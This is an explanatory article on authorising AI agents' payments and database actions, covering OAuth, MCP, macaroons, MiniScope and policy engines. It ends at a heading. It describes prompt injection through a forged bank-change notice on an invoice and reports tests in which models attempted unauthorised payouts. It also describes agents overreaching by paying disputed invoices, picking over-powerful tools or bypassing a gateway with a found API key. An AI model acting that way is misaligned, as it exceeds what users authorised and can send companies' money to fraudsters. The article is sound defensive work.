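# Limiting what AI agents can execute in databases, payment systems and other financial APIs

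## How an AI agent comes to run a query or move money

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling software tools. A tool can do almost anything a program can, such as look up a row in a database, refund a customer, place a trade or send a bank transfer. Companies now connect agents to such systems with real credentials, so a sentence typed by an employee, or one in a stranger's email, can lead to a changed record or a payment. The security problem is to decide which queries, changes and payments an agent should be able to make, and to reliably block the rest.

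Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study also found that a growing share of the tools can take actions rather than only read data.

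### One invoice, three tool calls

A finance department might use an accounts-payable agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has three tools. The first, read_invoice, returns the text of an invoice. The second, query_suppliers, looks up a supplier's row in the company's supplier table, which includes the bank account on file. The third, send_payment(recipient, amount, reference), makes a bank transfer. A clerk asks the agent to pay a 4,200 euro invoice that arrived this morning. One line of the invoice is a notice that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number.

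The host program, which is the ordinary software around the model, first assembles a block of text called the context. It contains the company's standing instructions, the clerk's sentence and a description of each tool. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with arguments. Its first call is to read_invoice. The host program runs that function and adds the invoice text to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes a call to query_suppliers, and the host program runs it and adds the row with the old account number.

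Next the model writes a call to send_payment, with a recipient, the amount and an invoice number. The host program attaches a credential that the company stored when it set the agent up (typically an API key or an access token) and sends the request to the bank. The bank checks the credential, debits the company's account and returns a payment number. The payment number goes into the context too, and the model writes a message to the clerk saying that it has paid the invoice. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in this way, as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop.

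The model writes text, and other software turns some of that text into actions, so the model never contacts the bank directly. But when it writes the third call, it has to fill in the recipient field, and its input now contains two account numbers, one from the supplier table and one from the invoice. A cautious model might stop and ask the clerk, while another might choose the new account because the invoice is more recent than the table. Developers train models to give the user's instructions more weight than text from a document, but Christodorescu and colleagues consider that separation probabilistic at best.

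### Choosing an action and authorising it

In most finance departments, a person who proposes a payment cannot make it until someone else, or some rule, approves it. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, write that agents "commonly collapse two decisions that security systems separate", choosing an action and judging that it is permitted. They built a system that separates the two, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but the invoice example supports it. The host program established that a tool called send_payment exists and the bank established that the credential was valid, but nobody decided that the company wanted to pay this account.

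The gap is easy to miss because so many parties are involved. Surapani and colleagues point out that the party that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. Here they are the model, the clerk, the host program and the bank. Each can reasonably assume that another has done the checking.

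Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three widely known toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Unless developers add approval steps themselves, the model's decision to make a call is enough for it to run. In a test on a mock system, he gave LangChain's default code a fixed model output that asked to switch a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the code made the change. The audit is one researcher's work, he proposes his own control as the remedy, and he could not see what Stripe's remote servers may add.

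Language models don't require this design. *Agentao* (2026) describes a host program in which one setting determines which tools the model can see, and a separate permission check then allows each call, refuses it or asks a person.

### What the usual controls would check

Four terms recur in discussions of agent security, and people often use them loosely. The invoice helps to tell them apart.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The bank authenticates the company by its credential, and the company authenticated the clerk when he logged in. Both checks pass no matter which account number the model writes, because the request comes from the company.

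Authorisation determines whether a party may take a particular action. How much it prevents depends on how specific the rule is. "This agent may send payments" allows a payment to a new account, whereas "This agent may pay accounts in the supplier table, up to the amount of the invoice" blocks it. Restrictions can also be lost when permission passes between systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person, after which the software issues a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly but cannot enforce the restriction because the credential doesn't include it. A payment credential can lose its list of payees in the same way.

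Input validation checks the form of values. It can reject a negative amount, an empty reference or an account number whose check digits are wrong. A fraudster needs a working account to receive the money, so his account number will pass these checks.

Sandboxing puts the agent's software in an isolated environment that limits the files, network addresses and system functions it can reach. A sandbox could confine the accounts-payable agent to the invoice folder, the supplier database and the bank. That would stop it from sending the supplier list to an outside server. The agent could still send the bad payment, because the sandbox has to let it reach the bank.

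So of the four, only authorisation can catch this payment, and only if the rule covers the recipient. The recipient and the amount are both protected arguments, which means that each needs its own check because it determines who is affected or by how much.

### Three causes of harm

An attacker could have planted the new account number on the invoice through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that causes it to follow the attacker's instructions. A crude injection tells the agent to ignore the supplier table, while a better one is a polite notice of new bank details, a trick fraudsters have long played on human clerks. Mellafe Zuvic tried the polite notice on a replica of a payment agent, and two low-cost models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, attempted the unauthorised payout in ten trials out of ten. Flagship models did better in his wider set of injection tests.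 On average, 15 of them attempted the forbidden call in 19 per cent of runs, against 60 per cent for 12 low-cost models, and one flagship model never attempted it. These were attempts in a test environment he designed, so they are weak evidence of how often real companies lose money.

Agents can't simply ignore instructions in documents, because much of their usefulness depends on following some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is outside text that changes the agent's behaviour. They distinguish harmful injections from useful adjustments by where the text came from and how large a change it causes. Zhou and Zhang base the distinction on authority. An agent may use a trusted directory to find the address of a partner the user has approved, but an instruction in a document to send a copy to someone else is a request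 for a new permission. By that test, the invoice can supply an amount and an invoice number but cannot add a payee.

An agent overreaches when it takes an action beyond what the user authorised. This can happen without an attacker, and the agent may appear to have good intentions. For example, an agent asked to pay one invoice might notice that the same supplier has two older unpaid invoices and pay those as well, when the company was withholding the money because of a dispute. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that an agent should infer helpful steps, "but it should not invent new authority". This standard is hard to apply because users give vague instructions and expect the agent to fill in the details. A filter that looks for hostile text doesn't help, because overreach can occur without any.

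The remaining cause is a fault in the tool or API. If send_payment expects an amount in cents and its description doesn't mention this, a model that correctly reads a 4,200-euro invoice and enters 4200 will pay the supplier 42 euros. Faults in how software handles approvals are more serious. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories from three agent products in use, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the software then did. With the accounts-payable agent, this would happen if a clerk approved a payment to the supplier's old account and the software paid the new one. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. This would happen if the company blocked a supplier and a payment approved the day before still went out.

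### The older principles

Computer security dealt with most of this long before language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles that engineers still use. Two come up constantly in work on agents. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, which limits the damage from an accident or attack. Complete mediation means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder added that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Relying on a remembered result is more or less what went wrong in the five stale approvals.

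Both rules are harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. An engineer can read a conventional program and list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed program to read, and that nobody knows the right permissions until the user has stated the task. Least privilege also does not resolve the invoice case, because paying invoices is the agent's job and even a minimal set of tools includes send_payment.

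*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why that is dangerous with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

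Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources" with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have worked, since there were other sensitive files and legitimate reasons to write to the directory. His solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who could not open the billing file would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler. The accounts-payable agent is in the compiler's position because it holds the company's authority to pay but takes the payee's name from whoever wrote the invoice. If anything, its position is worse, because the person who misdirected Hardy's compiler was a user of the system, while anyone with an email address can send the agent an invoice.

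In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had concentrated on the military's need to keep secrets and neglected businesses' need for correct records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, summarises the policy they proposed as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

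Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a sensitive operation alone. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives an example from accounts payable, where a clerk who prepares a voucher may not issue the cheque for it. The example agent can bypass this separation even though it has no tool for editing the supplier table, because send_payment accepts any account number. The agent can in effect add a new payee and pay them in one step.

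A well-formed transaction is a change that users can make only through an approved procedure that keeps the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every debit has a matching credit. An agent that writes its own database commands bypasses any such procedure, so it could mark an invoice as paid without paying it.

### What is different about money

A wrong database entry can usually be repaired if someone has kept a backup. A bank transfer is generally much harder to undo, because once the money has reached the other account, the sender may depend on the recipient's cooperation or on a bank acting before the recipient moves the money. Cutting off the agent doesn't stop a payment in progress. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing a credential blocks later requests but does not cancel one the service has already received.

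Retries are a more mundane danger. Suppose the bank's reply to send_payment never arrives. The payment may or may not have gone through, and an agent that tries again may pay 8,400 euros instead of 4,200. Ordinary payment software gives both attempts the same identifier so that the bank can recognise the repeat. Agents can unintentionally defeat this safeguard. Zhou and Zhang warn that after a timeout, an agent may rethink the task and change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool. If it sends two payments of 2,100 euros with new references, the bank will not recognise them as a repeat.

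Spending limits have a similar weakness when several agents share them. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. They buy two, although neither has exceeded its own limit. A company that gives its agents a shared limit of 10,000 euros a day has the same problem if two agents check the remaining balance at the same moment and each spends 6,000. The system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step.

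Finally, the records have to reconcile: every line on the bank statement should match an entry in the company's ledger, and every ledger entry should match an invoice. If the agent pays the right supplier the right amount under the wrong reference, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the company may pay it again in the next payment run.

### Where the limit could go

People who work on this disagree about which part of the system should enforce the limits. Some would put the limit in the credential, so that the agent has only a narrow permission, such as one payment of up to 4,200 euros to one supplier. Others would have a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, allow or refuse each tool call under fixed rules. Others prefer to enforce limits in the database or the bank's API, because every request goes there, whoever sent it. Another approach is to track where data came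 from and refuse the payment because the account number came from the invoice. Engineers who expect all of these to fail sometimes would rather limit the damage with a sandbox and a separate bank account that never holds much money. Some would leave hard cases to the judgement of the model, a second model that reviews its actions, or a person.

These proposals can be combined, and Zhou and Zhang treat several of them as complementary. The main disagreement is about how far to trust fixed rules. Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on a model as the guard because, even if it refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1 per cent it allows. But fixed rules require someone to know in advance what each task will need, and Christodorescu and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows this for an agent until the user makes a request.

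## The case for narrow, signed credentials

In the invoice example, the host program sends every payment request with a key that the company stored when it set up the agent. The key works for any payee and any amount, and the bank's log shows only that the company made the payment. Specialists in digital identity would replace that key first. They believe an agent should never use a user's full login, and that its credential should record who delegated what to whom.

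South (2025) makes this case in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards that many websites use. The paper contrasts impersonation with delegation. An agent impersonates a clerk when it uses the clerk's login, because the bank then cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and a credential showing that it acts for the clerk within stated limits. The company can then see from the logs whether the clerk or the agent made a payment, and it can block the agent without blocking the clerk.

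Narrow credentials also don't depend on the model behaving well. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however sophisticated its reasoning. But companies typically set up an agent with every permission its role might ever need. Microsoft (2026), which sells identity software for agents, recommends managed identities and least privilege. It argues that an agent may work across several systems in one task, so a single wrong permission can do more damage than in an ordinary automated account.

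### OAuth step by step

Most of these proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. If the bank in the example supported it, the process would go like this:

1. The clerk connects the agent to the bank. The host program (the client, in OAuth's terms) opens the bank's login page in his browser and asks for a scope, which is a label for a kind of operation. Here the scope is payments:write.
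2. The clerk logs in on the bank's own page. The bank's authorisation server, the system that issues credentials, shows him what the client wants and he approves it. The client never receives his password.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and proves in doing so that it is the program that started the process.
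4. When the model writes a call to send_payment, the client sends the request to the bank's payment API with the access token attached.
5. The payment API checks that the token is genuine and still valid, that its scope covers payments, and that its audience (the service that should accept it) is this API.

The audience check is useful if a token ends up in the wrong place. For example, a dishonest service cannot take a token meant for itself and use it at the bank.

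None of these checks covers the account number, because a scope usually specifies what an application may do, but not to whom or for how much. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a collection of ten popular services' scopes, that Gmail has 10 scopes for 79 API methods and Google's storage service has 5 for 81. Slack divides its 247 methods much more finely, into 84 scopes, but its standard permission to send a message still typically covers anyone in the workspace.

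Developers also request more permissions than they need. Zhu and colleagues examined nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors and found that six requested more than their advertised features required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods allowed it to change and delete emails, although its interface offered only reading. The results are from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. An overly broad token also contributed to an accident at the software company PocketOS.

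### Putting the payee and amount into the permission

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, addressed the width of scopes in 2023 with rich authorisation requests (RFC 9396). Instead of a label, the client sends a structured description of what it wants to do. For the invoice, it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
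  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "4200.00" },
  "creditorName": "The supplier",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE89370400440532013000" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1187"
}
```

The bank now shows the clerk these details instead of only a request to "make payments", and ties them to the token. If the model later writes a different account number into the call, the payment API compares the call with the token and refuses. An exact amount would also catch the error where the agent enters 4200 and the tool reads it as cents, because the resulting payment of 42 euros would not match, whereas a maximum amount would allow it.

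This protection depends on the bank. RFC 9396 provides a structure for the payment fields, but each API's designers decide which fields to include and write the code that checks each payment against them. If the bank's API reads only the scope, the extra fields have no effect.

Token exchange (RFC 8693, from 2020) lets a token record who is acting and for whom. The client sends the clerk's and the agent's credentials to the authorisation server and receives a new token, which names the clerk in its "sub" (subject) field and the agent in its "act" (actor) field. If the agent passes the work to a second agent, the server can nest the first agent's name inside the second's to record the chain. But under RFC 8693, services must base their decision only on the user and the current actor, so the names of earlier actors are more useful for investigating a payment afterwards than for refusing it.

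Two fields also assume the agent works for one person. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may repeat the figures to colleagues who are not allowed to see them. South knows of no widely used protocol for an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen copy useless. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client signs a short statement with the private key, which never leaves its machine. The statement covers the address and type of the request but not its contents, so DPoP does not protect the payee or the amount. It also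 does not help against a misled agent, because the host program will sign the bad request with the right key.

Short lifetimes have the same weakness. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day, but a misled agent needs only a second or two to send a payment. South therefore suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. For the invoice, the limit would be one operation. The bank would have to count a retry with the same identifier as the same operation, or a request that failed on the way would use up the only attempt.

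### Passing on a smaller permission

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a second agent send the payment. The second agent needs some authority, but less than the first. Attenuation means passing on a credential that can only be narrower than the original.

Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, allow this without any contact with the issuer. The bank keeps a secret key K. It gives the token an identifier and computes a signature with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Whoever holds the token can then add a restriction, known as a caveat, by computing a new signature with the old signature as the key:

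```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7731: payments from the company account")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee is the supplier's account on file")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount is at most 4200 EUR")
```

The first agent passes on the text of the three lines and the last signature, s2, but keeps s0 and s1. The second agent can add another caveat in the same way. It cannot remove one, because that would require s0 or s1, which it cannot compute from s2. The bank has K, so it recalculates the final signature from the text and compares it with the one it received. It then checks the payment against each caveat.

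South compares this method with token exchange, in which the agent goes back to the authorisation server for a narrower token each time. Token exchange is slower, but it gives the company one place to set policy and withdraw access. Macaroons, and a newer format named Biscuits, don't need that contact with the server, so they suit agents that delegate often or across companies. However, they make permissions hard to withdraw. If the clerk cancels the first agent's access, the copies that agent has already passed on are not automatically cancelled, a problem South calls largely unsolved. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol for broadcasting such cancellations between services, but every service in the chain has to be set up to receive them.

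Caveats also limit each copy of a token separately, so two helpers can each pay the same invoice once without exceeding their own limits. To prevent this, a central system has to keep count. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, Bounded Agents, that does so by recording each session's history and remaining budget, though its guarantee assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time.

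Zhou and Zhang point out a more basic limit of these chains, which is that the cryptography doesn't check whether the original permissions were right for the task. In several research systems, software that may include a language model chooses those permissions, and the cryptography then reliably stops anyone from widening them.

### What MCP requires and leaves open

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, so its rules determine much of what companies get by default. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The standard is therefore in wide use, though downloads are a poor guide to the number of working agents.

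The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover tools that an agent reaches over the web, while a tool running on the user's own computer takes its credentials from its environment, in practice often an API key in a settings file. The specification recommends, but does not require, that web-based tools with authorisation follow its process, which builds on OAuth 2.1. In that process, the client must state which server each token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other service and may not pass the client's token on to another service.

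That last rule closes one gap but leaves another, because the server for send_payment still has to connect to the bank, and South notes that MCP does not fully standardise how. A developer could write a server that accepts only narrow, short-lived tokens from the agent and then calls the bank with the company's all-purpose key. This setup would conform to the specification, but the bank would receive the same unlimited credential as before.

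The specification's guidance on how broad permissions should be consists mostly of recommendations. Clients should ask for few scopes at first and request more when a call needs them. Model Context Protocol (2025), published that November, added this procedure to the standard. When a token is too narrow, the server's error message lists the missing scopes and the client asks the user to approve them. The server may consider the call's arguments when deciding which scopes to require, so a bank could require a special scope for a new payee.

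Two details can make credentials broader than necessary. When the client requests new scopes, it also requests all the earlier ones, to keep permissions it may need again. An agent that reads invoices and makes one payment at noon could therefore still have the right to make payments that afternoon. And if a server doesn't initially state which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to be minimal, but a hurried developer could include every scope.

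The core MCP specification does not build on rich authorisation requests, token exchange or DPoP. The July 2026 changes mainly tightened the existing process. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, says they include a check on which authorisation server sent a response and a reminder that a client's credentials belong to the server that issued them.

The maintainers acknowledge the larger gap. Announcing their plans, Model Context Protocol (2026) described today's authorisation as "built around a person approving access in a browser", but more and more callers are programs running in the cloud for a user who isn't present, or agents that delegate narrower tasks to other agents. The roadmap, updated in November, adds that existing servers rely on "pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It lists DPoP and token exchange as work for the coming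 period, with the next release due on 30 March 2027, but warns that none of this is a firm commitment.

Much of that work depends on the IETF, where most proposals for agents are drafts that can still change or lapse. OAuth 2.1 was also a draft when the July specification cited it. In October 2025 South listed several proposals that bear on delegation. One, *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, would identify both the user and the agent in the token. It was then an individual submission that no working group had adopted. Another, the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, had a working group's backing and lets a company's login system vouch for an employee to an outside service. This draft has come furthest in practice, because MCP's extension for centrally managed company access relies on it and the maintainers have declared that extension stable.

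### Signed payment instructions

An access token shows that an agent may call the bank but contains no record of what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, adds this record through mandates, digitally signed instructions that a seller or a bank can check later. As South describes the protocol, a user's general request becomes an Intent Mandate, such as an instruction to buy two tickets for Saturday's concert if they cost less than 200 euros. When the agent has found tickets, the user signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase. If the user authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, but only for a purchase that meets the conditions exactly.

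A user who signs the cart has at least seen the seller and the price. If the agent signs instead, someone or something has to decide whether the cart meets the user's conditions. Software can check a condition like "less than 200 euros", but "good seats" takes judgement, and an attacker's listing can influence a model's judgement. The user's signature on a vague instruction therefore proves less about the purchase than a signature on a precise one.

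Card companies have long replaced card numbers with tokens, which are substitute numbers that work only in a particular setting, such as one phone. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, which both launched in April 2025, extend this to agents. The network issues a token for an agent the cardholder has chosen, and the cardholder limits what the agent may buy. Stripe, a payment processor, followed in September 2025 with the Shared Payment Token, which lets an application such as ChatGPT pass a customer's payment method to a seller without revealing the card number.

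The table shows what each credential fixes, with a bank's OAuth token for comparison. The entries for Visa, Mastercard and Stripe describe the products at launch.

| Credential | Payer | Agent | Payee | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token with payment details (RFC 9396) | The user who approved it | Identified if the bank also uses token exchange | One account | One amount | Expiry of the token |
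| AP2 Intent Mandate | The user who signed it | Shops under the instruction | Any seller that meets the conditions | Any limit in the instruction | Any deadline in the instruction |
| AP2 Cart Mandate | The user | Signs only for tasks authorised in advance | The seller of that cart | The cart's total | One purchase |
| Visa agent token | The cardholder | An agent the cardholder chose | Depends on the cardholder's conditions | The cardholder's spending limit | Depends on the cardholder's conditions |
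| Mastercard agent token | The cardholder | An agent registered with Mastercard | Depends on the cardholder's permissions | Depends on the cardholder's permissions | Depends on the cardholder's permissions |
| Stripe Shared Payment Token | The customer's payment method | The application that issues it | One seller | A maximum | An expiry time |

Visa and Mastercard described the cardholder's controls only in general terms at launch, so how narrow their tokens are depends on which settings a cardholder is offered and uses. Stripe's token is the most specific of the three because it works for only one seller, whatever the customer's settings.

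All of these products are for shopping, but the accounts-payable agent pays a supplier by bank transfer. For transfers, South points to FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's stricter version of OAuth for banks. FAPI requires tokens bound to their holder, stronger proof of the client's identity and a log of what the user consented to. It predates agents and makes no provision for them. A bank that uses it can be confident that the request came from the company's software and that nobody has stolen the token, but neither was in doubt in the invoice case.

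### A valid token for the wrong payment

How well a narrow credential protects a payment depends on who sets its limits and when. Suppose the company's own software takes the account number from the supplier table and requests a token for that account before the agent opens the invoice. If an attacker has put a different account number in the invoice, the token doesn't cover it, and the bank refuses any payment to that account.

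If the agent reads the invoice before it requests the token, it may ask for permission to pay the new account. The bank's approval page then shows the clerk the right supplier name and amount but an unfamiliar account number, and a notice on the invoice gives a plausible explanation for the change. If he approves, the payment goes to the attacker with a valid token, a named user, a named agent and a complete delegation record. The same can happen with a macaroon if a misled agent writes the attacker's account into the caveat before passing the token on. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way, because it combined its own authority with a file name that someone else had supplied.

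Better credentials would still help in this case, since the company could trace the payment and see who approved it. They also limit overreach, because an agent with a token for one invoice cannot pay two older ones as well. But a signature only shows who approved an instruction, not that the approver understood it or that the facts in it were true.

Some agents don't use these credentials. South describes agents that click through web pages in the user's logged-in session. The bank sees the user's own session and has no separate token to inspect, so none of the limits in this section apply. A company that has narrowed its API tokens gains little if it also lets an agent use the bank's website.

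### Permissions for tasks nobody can predict

The invoice is an easy case for a narrow credential because the company knows the payee and the amount beforehand. A request such as "find out why this supplier keeps complaining and sort it out", however, might need the supplier table, three months of email, a credit note and a payment, or none of them. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants permission, because the agent picks its next step after seeing earlier results. South concedes that authorising flexible agents in advance is "at odds with least privilege".

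Leaving the choice of tool to the model doesn't work well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30 per cent of cases.

MiniScope is the most developed reply to this objection. Zhu and colleagues have the agent write out the tool calls it intends to make, and ordinary software then works out the smallest set of scopes that would allow them. This is harder than it sounds because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, an application can get access to 24 of the 37 API methods through more than one branch of the hierarchy of scopes. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a poor result, since two scopes of ten methods each may together allow more than a single scope of twelve that covers both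 calls. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem:

```
minimise   the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v
so that    for every planned call, at least one chosen scope permits it
where      x(v) is 1 if the software chooses scope v, and 0 if not
```

MiniScope gives each scope a weight based on how many API methods it allows. After choosing the scopes, it asks the user to approve any that the agent does not already have. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, as with permissions on a phone. The agent gets a session token and never receives the real credentials. MiniScope checks each call and attaches the real credential only if the call falls within the approved scopes.

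Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reply to an email about an event. The agent first asks for permission to read. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, so the agent revises its plan and MiniScope asks the user for full access to the mailbox. The user, who wanted only a reply, can see that the request is suspicious and refuse it. The attack fails, although in the example the reply isn't sent either.

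The system added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time of tasks. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the minimal set 70 to 83 per cent of the time and open ones 20 to 34 per cent. At worst, the scopes they chose allowed an average of 2.19 times as many methods as necessary. A solver always finds the minimal set and costs less to run. The study used models from 2024 and 2025 and requests written by a language model, so newer models might close some of that gap.

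"Minimal" can be ambiguous, however. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their best answer is the only one. Suppose an agent can look up a supplier through a scope that also opens the contracts, or through one that also opens the payroll. Neither scope contains the other. MiniScope's default would choose the one that allows fewer methods, but that count treats reading a balance the same as sending a transfer. Developers can replace the cost formula with one that gives more weight to moving money, but then someone has to decide on the weights. The same paper notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for excess privilege, excludes scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had the greater privilege. Its scores therefore don't cover the cases where least privilege is hardest to define.

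A bigger limitation for payments, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within the approved scopes and changes only the arguments. The accounts-payable agent plans to read the invoice, look up the supplier and send a payment, whether the invoice has the correct account number or a fraudulent one. Both plans need the same scopes, so the fraudulent payment goes through.

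*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which the host program sets an upper limit on the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent has seen any file or tool output. Sub-agents can receive parts of that authority. An instruction hidden in a file comes too late to raise the limit. In the invoice case, such a limit could restrict payments to accounts already in the supplier table, which would block the fraud. It would also block payment to a supplier who really had changed banks until someone outside the task updated the table, a delay most finance departments would probably want.

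Even a limit fixed early usually comes from the user's words. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, which derives permissions from a natural-language description of the task, and warn that the description may be ambiguous or that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user meant. They also want researchers to look beyond the attacks that such systems prevent and measure, for example, how often the systems refuse legitimate calls and how much they bother users.

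### How often to ask

The narrower an agent's permissions, the more often it has to ask a person for approval. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes in a few seconds, and no one can approve each of them. People who get too many requests start to approve them without reading them, so past some point additional requests make the system less safe.

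MiniScope reduces the number of confirmations by grouping similar calls under one scope. Zhu and colleagues simulated about three months of Gmail use and found that users would have to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated user that weighed each decision faced a quarter as many confirmations as it would have if each method needed its own permission. Even 18 per cent is a lot for someone who uses an agent to save time, and the simulation doesn't account for users getting tired of being asked.

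South's main alternative to individual approvals is a policy. For example, a marketing department would set a budget and a list of approved campaigns once, and the advertising service would enforce them on every change. For requests outside the policy, South suggests an existing standard that sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent continues other work. MCP's extension for company access goes further and lets administrators decide which servers employees can use. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, employees then get their connections at first login without approving each one. That removes many prompts, but it moves the decision to an administrator who doesn't know what any particular task needs.

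Zhu and colleagues considered checking arguments such as a message's recipient, but left this as an optional extension because they feared it would overwhelm users with questions. That seems right for email. A company makes far fewer payments than its staff send messages, and each mistake costs more, so it has better reason to check every payee. It wouldn't have to ask a person each time if it could enforce the rule from the invoice example, which ties payments to the supplier table. The bank cannot apply that rule from a token because it has no access to the table, so software on the company's side would have to look up the account each time the agent tries to pay.

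## The case for checking every call outside the model

Software that looks up the account each time the agent tries to pay is a simple policy engine. Supporters of a wider version want such a check on every call the model writes, for any tool. They treat each call as an untrusted request. The model can still choose what to try, but ordinary code determines whether the call runs.

Supporters of outside checks mainly argue that a model can't reliably guard against text it is also reading and acting on. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out that safety instructions in a prompt rely on the same model to interpret untrusted data and to enforce its own limits, so a successful injection can also change how it enforces them. (They work at Redpanda, a data company that uses a check of this kind in production.) Fixed rules also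 make it less important to know why the model wrote a bad call. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the same rule blocks a payment to an unlisted account whether the cause was an injected instruction or a backdoor trained into the model.

### From proposal to payment

*AgentCap*, the system Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, shows the usual path of a call. The model writes the call and a description of its purpose. A wrapper around the company's MCP tools then requests permission from the policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it issues a capability token, which is a signed, short-lived credential for one action on one resource. A gateway receives the call with its token, verifies the token, forwards the call to the tool and returns the result. If the engine denies the request, the tool never receives the call.

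Checking calls at a gateway works only if the agent has no other route to the bank. An agent that can also run commands on a company computer might find the bank's API key in a settings file and make payments without going through the gateway. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in its own system. Users can install the system as a proxy without changing the agent, but the proxy does not cover built-in tools that bypass MCP.

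Suresh and Gao also have to trust the engine, the wrapper, the gateway, the signing keys and the connections between them. They have to trust the configuration too, because a person decides which arguments need protection and which sources may justify them. Millstone and colleagues add that the platform must attach the agent's identity to each call separately from the arguments the agent writes. Otherwise, an agent with narrow rules could pose as one with wider rules. They also need software to translate each call into the terms the rules use. If a payment call has an optional field that splits the money between two accounts, and the translation ignores that field, a rule about payees will check only one of the accounts.

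### AgentCap and the invoice

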